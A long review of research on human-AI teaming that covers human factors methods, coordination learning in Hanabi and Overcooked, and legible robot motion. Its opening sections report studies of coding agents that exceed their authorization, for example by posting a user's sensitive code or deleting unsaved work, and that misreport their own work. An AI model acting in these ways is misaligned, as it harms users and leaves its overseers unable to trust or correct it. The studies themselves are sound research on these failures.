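Staged tests avoid the problem of unnoticed failures because researchers can inspect everything the agent did. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user hasn't authorised. In one, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

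Zhang and colleagues tested four models in three agent frameworks, with low and high reasoning effort, in 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so a test that only checks whether the agent finished would miss the problem. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing took unauthorised actions less often.

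In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped their authority more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of their authority. If so, agents should overstep less often when doing so would cause direct harm. The rate was slightly lower in those cases (17.9% compared with 20.8%), but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

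Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That would follow only if everyday tasks resembled the test, in which every task includes a known way to overstep and a pressure that might lead the agent to do it. Suppose that a share t of everyday tasks contains such a trap and that agents never overstep in the others. The everyday rate is then

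0.192 × t

If one task in 20 contains a trap, agents would overstep in about 1% of tasks. The true rate could be higher, because the test counts only the unauthorised actions listed for each task.

Qu and colleagues measured the 17.1% rate for Claude Code without a consent paragraph when it was running GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. Both results come from 76 hand-picked scenarios. When Qu and colleagues also varied other task features, such as the style of the request and the number of distracting files, the effect of removing the paragraph with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

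In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), 13 of 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes in Claude Code, 54 in Codex and 24 in Qwen Code. None did after the researchers added a statement of what the agent could do. More tasks also ended in the correct state, with the share rising from 25% to 94% for Claude Code. Explicit instructions from users may not always prevent overreach, though, because Lemkin and Yue both gave them.

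### What happens in real coding sessions?

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the most common problem in 20,574 logged sessions between developers and coding agents was the agent breaking an explicit constraint. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. A second check removed claims that the logs didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

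The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.3% of episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27.0%, and misreported its own work in 22.6%. In 10.2% it went beyond the request, for example by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. An episode could involve more than one of these problems.

Stating a limit therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect it in ordinary work. An instruction can get lost over a long session, as Yue's did, but Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of episodes to lost context. More often, the agent had clearly received the instruction but didn't follow it. The 38.3% figure may overstate how common broken constraints are compared with other failures, because developers who have stated a limit are more likely to object when the agent crosses it.

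Unlike incident databases and Reddit posts, the logs include sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they allow a rough estimate of how often problems occur. Agents went beyond the request in 10.2% of episodes, or about eight times for every 100 sessions, although some sessions contained several such episodes. This figure includes minor extras that delayed the developer only briefly, but leaves out anything that developers missed, tolerated or undid without comment. The developers also chose to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

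Trends are hard to interpret even when the number of sessions is known. Episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. On Reddit, the share of failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over roughly the same period. The two studies define their categories differently, and a category's share can rise because other failures have become rarer.

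Serious damage was rare. In about 90% of the episodes, the developer only wasted effort or lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. In one, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. The count is uncertain because the language model that rated severity matched the experts' ratings only 64% of the time.

These results come from sessions with a developer present to object. Among problems whose outcome was logged, the agent fixed 91.5% after the developer objected and 3.0% unprompted. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as agents work longer without supervision. Developers already tend to delegate broader tasks to agents that run from the command line than to those built into a code editor. When command-line agents caused damage, it extended beyond the code to the wider project or outside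 systems in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for agents in an editor.

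## What has human factors research contributed?

Human factors researchers were studying how people share work with machines decades before coding agents existed. At first they mostly asked which tasks to give the machine. Later they paid more attention to how people and machines can see and influence each other's work, which matters more when the machine does something unexpected.

### Levels and stages of automation

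*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance and proposed a scale of automation. In its best-known form, the scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, so it will act even if the operator is away.

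*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a single number for the level of automation describes the whole system poorly. A radiology program might automatically mark suspicious areas on a scan but leave the diagnosis to the doctor, whereas a coding agent may do all four stages.

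The National Academies committee reviewed experiments on levels of automation and judged that AI is most useful, and least likely to leave people unaware of what is going on, when it helps them understand a situation. People are most likely to lose track when AI takes over a whole function, from gathering data to acting. Intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed than full automation does, but they generally don't solve the problem. Researchers disagree about how reliably the degree of automation predicts what happens when the automation fails, and Jamieson and Skraaning describe a "frustrating discrepancy" between such predictions and real life.

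Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to dividing up tasks by listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Such lists leave out how automating one task changes the rest of the job. A driver who leaves the route to a satnav, for example, stops learning the roads and takes on the new task of noticing when the satnav is wrong. The engineers David Kaber and Mica Endsley defend levels of automation on the grounds that designers have to decide how much to automate, and that levels can change during the work. Their defence is fair, but a designer who chooses level 5, at which a person must approve each action, still has to work out what that person needs to see.

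### What makes a machine a "team player"?

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people need when they work together. They must be able to predict and direct one another, and they need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. They also need what the paper calls a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, clear up misunderstandings and signal before dropping out. Drivers have such an agreement about the rules of the road. Someone rushing a patient to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others that the car will no longer behave as they expect. An AI agent that reports work it never did, a common complaint on Reddit, breaks the agreement without warning.

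Common ground takes effort to maintain. At an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still called a staff member to make sure he had noticed it, because the display didn't show the commander who had seen the event.

Problems in automated systems often go unnoticed until they are serious. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. They may find out only when the autopilot is near its limit and they have to take over. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound either too early, so that crews hear too many alarms, or too late to help. Klein and colleagues want automation to signal when it is having difficulty, as a good teammate would, but acknowledge that this is hard to build.

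They also point out that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable. For example, people can't learn where things are in a menu that keeps moving the most popular items to the top. This was an argument, not an experimental result, but it applies to any AI assistant that adjusts to its user.

### Coactive design

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties that designers should build in from the start: people must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned similar ideas into a design method with three requirements:

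- Observability means that each partner can see and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status, and what the other knows about the task and surroundings.
- Predictability means that each acts consistently enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability means that each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The aim is to have enough of each, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. The relevant information depends on how the partners rely on each other. Johnson and colleagues call a dependency "hard" if the work can't go ahead without help, and "soft" if help is optional but useful, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. They believe that handling soft dependencies well is often what separates great teams from good ones.

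Designers find these dependencies by filling in a table. They break the job into steps and use colours to rate how well one partner could do each step and how much the other could help. For the partner doing the step, green means able, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means partly able but needing help, and red means unable. For the partner helping, green means the help would save effort, yellow means it would make the step more reliable, orange means the step requires it, and red means the partner cannot help.

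Suppose that a robot is searching a damaged building for casualties while its operator watches from outside. The operator's screen shows the robot's camera view and a map on which the robot ticks off each room. The operator has two buttons, "stop" and "next room". Part of the table might look like this:

| Step | Robot does it | Operator helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a route | Green: plans one from the map | Green: knows which rooms are usually occupied |
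| Push open a blocked door | Orange: can move only light debris | Red: is outside the building |
| Recognise a casualty | Yellow: sometimes mistakes blankets for people | Yellow: can judge from the camera view |
| Confirm that a room is clear | Yellow: overlooks areas hidden by furniture | Yellow: can tell that a sofa may hide someone |

The team can't get through the blocked door, because the robot isn't strong enough and the operator can't help. They need a stronger robot or a firefighter, and until one arrives the map should show the room as unsearched.

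The last row shows a missing signal and a missing control. To judge whether a room is clear, the operator needs to see which parts of the floor the camera has covered, but the map shows only a tick. If the operator spots a gap, neither button can send the robot back to look behind the sofa. Predictability is also a problem, because unless the robot always pauses before ticking off a room, the operator has to watch constantly to catch it in time. Adding a coverage map, a "look here" command and a pause would let the operator help without taking over the search.

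The designer then repeats the exercise with the roles reversed. If a firefighter searches and the robot keeps the map, the robot needs a signal showing which rooms the firefighter has finished. A table covering only the robot's work would omit that signal.

Roboticists use the method on real machines. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies a colour-coded analysis to a humanoid robot that approaches and opens a door. The thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) bases its interfaces for programming and supervising a robot on the same principles.

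Johnson and colleagues tested coactive design in a virtual contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A remote operator had to guide a simulated humanoid robot as it crossed rough ground, drove a vehicle and attached a hose to a tap. The team automated picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt and replaying it as a script. The script failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't check its own grip, as their table showed, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. Replaying the script one step at a time, with a preview of each movement, let the operator see a bad grip coming but not correct it. The version that worked let the operator change, repeat or skip any step.

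Over five attempts at the hose task, the team ran 50 scripts. Half needed no intervention, and the team recovered from all eight that failed. It won the contest with 52 points out of 60, while the runners-up scored 39. The teams also differed in software and skill, so the ranking can't show how much the design method contributed. The team's records of its own controls are more informative. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% moved individual joints, and by the team's account three of the five attempts would have failed without that option. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed it.

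The way a robot moves can also make it predictable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, cites experiments in which a robot's movement affected how well people worked with it, even when the movement was part of the robot's own task.

### Showing what an agent is doing, why, and what comes next

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory used Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to develop a model of what an agent's display should show. Level 1 is what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, Level 2 is why, and Level 3 is what the operator should expect to happen. One display for a robot that accompanies soldiers showed the robot's current resources at Level 1, its priorities in following the squad at Level 2, and the effect on its future resources at Level 3. The display also showed how uncertain this information was.

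*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested three levels of transparency in an agent that helped participants direct a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. In three missions out of eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. With more transparency, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time. The improvement in performance matters more than the increase in trust, because participants who trusted the agent completely would have been wrong in three missions out of eight.

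Other experiments broadly agree, but their results are less consistent. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, eight of them based on Chen's model and about half in military settings. Transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the display fitted into the operator's main screen. An earlier review it discusses found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

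More trust isn't always the right goal. In two studies reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, operators' trust rose with transparency, but also showing the agent's uncertainty didn't raise it further. That may be good, because an agent's uncertainty is a reason to be careful. In an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated drone swarm, described in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, trust based on the swarm's reliability led people to rely on it more, whereas trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections.

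### Shifting control and training for disruptions

Levels of automation can change over time. In adaptive automation, the system decides when to take on more work or hand some back, for example after a critical event or when the person's performance drops. In adaptable automation, the person makes that decision. The National Academies committee cites experiments in which alternating between manual and automated control reduced workload, improved performance and helped people retain their skills. Kaber and Endsley found that the level of automation mainly affects situation awareness, while the share of time spent under automation mainly affects workload.

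The US Air Force uses adaptive automation in fighter aircraft to take over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The committee says this has saved several lives but may make pilots more complacent. The system has to activate automatically because an unconscious pilot couldn't switch it on. According to a 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun, the few studies that compare adaptive with adaptable automation generally favour adaptable automation where there is more time. With adaptable automation, people choose when to shift control, so they can prepare for it, but in a crisis they may be too busy to choose.

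"Playbook" control reduces the work of giving instructions. The operator picks a ready-made plan, much as a sports team calls a play, and adjusts the details or leaves them to the machine. Plays have reduced workload in experiments, even in conditions the designers hadn't planned for. The committee warns that people who give such general instructions may lose track of what the system is doing. It also noted in 2022 that nobody had yet combined plays with more advanced AI, particularly deep learning.

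Teams can also prepare for surprises by practising them. Working around a failed display or a silent teammate makes a crew find ways of coordinating that it may not learn on normal missions. The evidence is mixed. Practice helped the drone crews with display failures but not with pilot failures, and the improvement may partly reflect general practice at flying the missions. The Air France co-pilots had rehearsed the failure they later faced, but without its error messages, which suggests that an exercise needs to reproduce what the crew will see as well as the fault.

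Training can teach people where a machine is likely to fail. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Talone in which some participants learned how a robot teammate's abilities changed with its surroundings, including which materials interfered with it. These participants were more likely to rely on the robot appropriately and to accept its judgement where those materials were absent.

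### What the National Academies asked for

The National Academies committee listed seven research needs for the interaction between people and AI. Two concern when and how to shift control and what each side must know when it shifts. Two concern playbooks and other general instructions. The others are sharing a task at intermediate levels of automation, managing several AI systems at different levels, and helping people regain awareness of a system that mostly runs by itself.

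On that last need, the committee points out that transparency helps only once someone is looking. Even a perfect display of an agent's plans doesn't help a user who is working in another window, so systems also need to draw attention to unusual events. Coding agents still do little of this. Those that Tang and colleagues studied rarely fixed a problem before the developer objected.

The committee also found few methods for analysing in detail how people and machines depend on each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) offers one that a computer can apply to a record of their actions. It counts an interdependence when one partner's action creates a condition that the other's later action requires:

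add(a) ⊆ pre(b)

Here add(a) is what the first partner's action makes true, and pre(b) is what must be true before the second partner can act. If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action made the second possible. To count as constructive, the exchange must also contribute to the goal and not loop, which rules out two cooks passing the same onion back and forth. You couldn't tell from a score for the finished meal whether the cooks had helped each other or one had done all the work. But the measure may miss soft dependencies, such as a warning about a hot pan, which can be useful even if nothing the other cook does requires it.

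*Physical AI* recommends that evaluations separate the team's competence from the robot's, report how much the partners have trained together, and identify gains that come from people changing their behaviour. If a warehouse speeds up because its workers have learned to stay out of a robot's way, a new crew won't get the same benefit on its first day.

### Safety analysis of human-autonomy teams

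Traditional safety analysis is used to find parts that might break. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method developed by Nancy Leveson that is also used to find harm from parts that each work correctly. Analysts check whether human operators have late or missing feedback, a wrong mental model or faulty instructions. Waymo's traffic jam in San Francisco was a failure of this type.

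In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose that designers analyse how people and an autonomous system will interact before they build the system. Their method starts with a diagram of two decision loops, one for the person and one for the machine. Each loop runs through observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. Wherever information crosses between the loops, the analyst asks how it could go wrong. The analyst checks whether the machine's output is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a small change in the input could cause a large one in the output. The analyst also asks whether the machine reports its uncertainty, whether it copes with conditions at the edge of what it was designed for, and whether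 people will use the output as the designer intended.

Larwood and colleagues' worked example is an imaginary AI that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. They based it on a 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In one possible failure, the controller can't understand the AI's recommendation in time. Traced forwards, this failure may lead the controller to ignore the AI from then on, or to follow it without understanding it. Traced backwards, it may come from unfamiliar data or from an order that keeps changing as small delays come in. Tracing backwards therefore suggests changing the order less often, which better explanations wouldn't achieve. Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method only on this invented case and don't test whether it finds more hazards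 than existing methods.

### Where the methods fit poorly with general-purpose agents

An interdependence table needs a list of steps, a rating for each partner and some idea of the setting. A designer can provide these for a search robot, but not for an agent that prepares a tax return in the morning and edits a database in the afternoon. The ratings can also go out of date if the provider updates the model. Safety analysis has a similar difficulty. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning people when a system nears the edge of the conditions it was designed for. They describe checking those limits as an open research problem even for specialised systems, and a general-purpose agent has no clear limits to check.

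Designers could analyse actions instead of whole jobs. Deleting a file requires much the same support in any job: a list of what will be deleted, a pause beforehand and a way to restore it. This wouldn't catch every problem, since an action that is harmless in one job, such as posting code on a forum, may be a serious breach in another.

Much of the research also assumes trained operators, such as pilots, who practise with their equipment and can expect to know its main controls. Even Summer Yue, who works in AI, apparently didn't know her agent's stop command. The 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction that Microsoft researchers published in 2019 better suit everyday users, who learn a product mostly by using it.

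Speed is another difference. van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht (2021), in *Teaming up with information agents*, note that software agents, unlike robots, are not limited by the speed of the physical world. They recommend having a separate handover phase between manual and automatic work, and reserving some of the person's attention for monitoring in case they have to take back control. However, there is no time for a handover if an agent can delete a database in seconds.

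Chen's transparency model is harder to apply when the agent is a language model. A designer can program a conventional robot to display the priorities that determine its route, but a language model's stated reason for an action may not be the real cause, as with the Replit agent's "panic". It is easier to establish what the agent has done, because the software can show a log of the agent's commands without relying on the model's account.

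## How can machine learning make AI partners easier to anticipate?

Better displays and controls help people follow a machine whose behaviour is already fixed. Machine learning researchers have also tried to change the behaviour itself to make it easier to anticipate. Many of their experiments use games, because an agent can practise for millions of rounds and the score measures how well a team did.

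### Why agents learn private conventions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding actions that lead to good results. An agent that needs a partner often practises with a copy of itself, which is called self-play. The method has produced programs that beat human experts at Go, but it works badly for cooperation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. An agent only gains when an opponent plays worse than it assumed, but when a partner does, both lose. In their example, an agent chooses the branch of a game that would earn the team 8 points if its partner also played perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and the team earns 1.

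Copies of an agent that train together can also settle on signals that nobody else knows. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, shows this well because players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The team scores up to 25 points by building five coloured stacks in order, and three wrong plays end the game early. Because hints are scarce, players give them extra meanings. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

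In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), each learning agent was consistent and did very well with a copy of itself, but agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero together. A person working with such an agent faces the same problem, and could learn its signalling conventions only by watching it for a long time.

### Practising with a model of human play

The most direct remedy is to let the agent practise with people, but few people will play millions of rounds, so Carroll and colleagues built a substitute. They recorded pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and serve as many onion soups as they can. They had about 16 usable games for each of five kitchens. They used half of this data to train a program to imitate human moves, then trained an agent to cook with the imitator. They used the other half to train a second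 imitator, which they kept for testing.

When paired with the test imitator, agents trained only with other agents did far worse than they had with agents like themselves, and the agent trained on human play did much better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agent trained on human play beat the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

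The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, perhaps because people adapt. They noticed, for example, that a self-play agent always carried soup along the same route and learned to keep out of its way. The imitator couldn't learn during a game, so the simulation may have exaggerated how badly self-play agents would do with people.

The agents also failed in recognisable ways. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and waited for its soup while its partner filled the bottom one. The agent trained on human play used both. Its advantage depended on how well the imitator modelled people, and it did less well in the two kitchens where the imitator was inaccurate. A planning program that relied on an inaccurate imitator sometimes got stuck in loops.

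### Practising with varied partners

Training an agent with partners that play in different styles should make it depend less on any one style. But variety among partners doesn't help if they all learned together. Carroll and colleagues trained a population of agents with one another, and these agents had much the same trouble playing with people as the self-play agents.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, which builds a varied set of training partners by searching for conventions that work well between two agents who share them but badly with the conventions it has already found. The final agent trains with the whole set. In a test with 25 people, it was the only one of four agents whose teams beat the average for people playing with an expert human partner. This evidence is limited, because the test used only one kitchen and the result was only just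 statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Partners can also differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent working in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. The agent had trained with a varied pool of partners, but they all aimed for the highest score and so made onion soup. When a person started collecting tomatoes, the agent kept adding onions, and the team produced worthless mixed soup. The proposed remedy is to include training partners whose preferences lower their scores.

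This resembles the problem of coding agents that do competent work but miss what the user wanted. Adding partners with different tastes helps only if the designer can imagine real users' tastes. *CooT* (2025) instead aims to have the agent adjust to its partner during the game. In its demanding human trial, each participant cooked with seven agents in each of three kitchens. Other work still relies on substitutes for people. *BCR-DRL* (2024), for example, evaluates its training method with programs that imitate people and with a deliberately erratic synthetic partner, so its results may not carry over to people who learn.

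### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues tried to stop agents from forming private codes. They illustrate their approach with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine and always scores 1 with its copy. With a separately trained agent, which has probably settled on another, its expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11 points. Two agents that both choose the 0.9-point lever score 0.9 every time.

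Self-play looks for a pair of strategies, π₁ and π₂, with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, instead maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers or two colours in Hanabi. During training, the method shuffles the labels separately for each agent, so "hint red" can't acquire a secret meaning that "hint blue" lacks.

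Hu and colleagues trained several Hanabi agents by each method and compared the agents' average scores when playing with their own training partner and when playing with the other agents. Some agents were also trained to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
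| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. For comparison, pairs of people on a Hanabi website average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

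The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 with separately trained versions of itself, more than twice its score with people. So agents that cooperate well with one another may still be poor partners for humans.

Other-Play doesn't remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when colours are shuffled because it doesn't depend on which colour the agent names. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that two strategies can be equally good under Other-Play but incompatible with each other, and separately trained agents may settle on different ones. Their extension breaks such ties consistently, but they acknowledge that the original problem was meant to rule out arbitrary tie-breaking.

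Other-Play also ignores labels that people can use to coordinate. Two people facing ten numbered levers might both choose number 1 because they share a sense of which number stands out.

### Do people prefer partners that score well?

The test with the board game club measured only scores. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues also asked people what they thought of their partners. Twenty-nine people each played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, whose hand-written rules follow conventions that human players use. They didn't know which partner was which.

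Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand, and thought it was the better player. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, but all three still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 57 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 28 with SmartBot.

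The 19 experienced players rated the Other-Play agent lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work when a partner follows unfamiliar conventions. Some participants reported a low mental workload with the Other-Play agent because they had given up trying to cooperate with it, so a designer who saw only the workload ratings might have mistaken them for a good result.

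These agents are now old, and a larger experiment produced partly different results. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) covers 241 people, who each played Hanabi with two agents from a set of eight. Agents trained by off-belief learning got some of the highest ratings. In its simplest form, this method trains an agent to act only on what the game reveals, without assuming that a partner's moves carry a hidden meaning. People can therefore prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one. The Other-Play agent again got low ratings, as did an agent trained for diversity, although these two had done best with unfamiliar AI partners.

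Team scores correlated only weakly with how people rated the agent. The correlation was 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The variety of an agent's actions correlated somewhat more strongly with ratings, at 0.30. Siu and colleagues point out that this link with variety may be specific to Hanabi, since people on a production line might want a partner that always does the same thing.

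People also disliked moves that looked foolish. Participants could press a button when their partner made a questionable move. In 43% of the presses that came after the partner played a card, that card was already known to be unplayable. Siu and colleagues calculate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often is associated with a nine-point drop in an agent's rating on a 35-point scale. But apart from the random agent, no agent discarded such cards in more than about 0.5% of its moves when playing with other AI, so the estimate extends beyond the data. The estimate is also a correlation, and agents that made this mistake may have had other faults that lowered their ratings.

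Siu and colleagues suggest either training agents to avoid moves that look like mistakes or telling people about such moves in advance and explaining the reasons for them. The first approach would also rule out good moves that look like mistakes. In a famous game of Go, for example, observers first thought a move by the program AlphaGo was a mistake, but later saw that it had been pivotal.

If scores don't capture what people think of a partner, researchers need other measures. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems and how much people feel they are working as a team. In one of its three studies, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

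Language models are less likely to start out with private codes, because they first learn from text that people wrote. They more often have trouble following a particular user's wishes, as when coding agents ignore a limit that the developer has just stated. The quiz players described earlier got better with practice at choosing between language-model teammates, but the improvement came from the players, and nobody had trained the agents to be easier to anticipate.

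### Predictable and legible motion

A person working beside a robot arm has to judge where it is going before it arrives. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

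In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give a formula for how predictable a robot's path is. They assume people expect a robot to move efficiently, so a path ξ becomes less predictable as its cost C rises. The cost could simply be the path's length.

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Legibility is the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal, G*, averaged over the movement:

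legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger near the start, because an early clue is more useful than a late one. To estimate the probability, the robot assumes that the observer compares how much closer the hand has come to each object. If all the goals seemed equally likely at first, then

P(G | hand at Q) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

V_G(S) is the cost of the best path to G from the starting point S, and V_G(Q) is the cost of the best path to G from the hand's current position Q.

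Suppose a red cup and a green cup stand 20 cm apart on a table, with the green cup on the right. The robot's hand starts 60 cm back from the point midway between them, and the cost function is distance in units of 10 cm. If the hand reaches straight for the green cup, halfway there it is 30.4 cm from the green cup and 33.5 cm from the red one. At that point, an observer should think it 58% likely that the robot wants the green cup, which is little better than a guess.

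Now suppose the hand swings out, so that halfway across the table it is 15 cm to the right of the straight path. It is then 31.6 cm from the green cup and 42.4 cm from the red one, and the probability rises to 75%. But this path is about 7 cm longer, which halves its predictability score. Someone who had asked for the green cup would wonder why the robot was taking a detour.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested legible and predictable paths on 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect was small.

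Other participants imagined the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. The direct path matched better for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, each gave a different reason for their answer. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. If people expect different things, a robot can't match everyone's expectations with a single definition of efficiency.

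Exaggeration also has a limit. With the formula alone, a robot could keep widening its swing to make the goal more certain in theory. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa add the condition C[ξ] ≤ β, which caps the cost of the path. In their studies, legible paths helped people within this cap, but paths beyond it confused them and made them less sure of the goal. People may have started to think the robot was broken instead of trying to work out which object it was moving toward.

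Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested legible motion, which signals the robot's goal, in a physical task shared by people and a robot. Such a task is harder than watching a video, and the work reports better performance, smoother collaboration and more trust. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), people in this line of research significantly preferred legible motion to predictable motion. That preference should depend on the task, since a person who already knows the goal gains nothing from a movement that signals it. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to vary how strongly a movement signals its goal.

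Sometimes it is the robot that has to guess the goal. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may want any of several objects, and the robot tries to help with the one it thinks most likely. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) has the robot choose movements that reveal its guess, so that the user can correct it. It scores each action a by a ratio:

P(a | the guessed goal) ÷ highest P(a | any other goal)

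A ratio of 3 means a user heading for the guessed goal would be three times as likely to make that movement as a user heading for the next most plausible goal. A ratio below 1 means the movement points to the wrong object. Scoring single actions suits shared control because the user may change direction at any moment, which would disrupt a path planned from start to finish.

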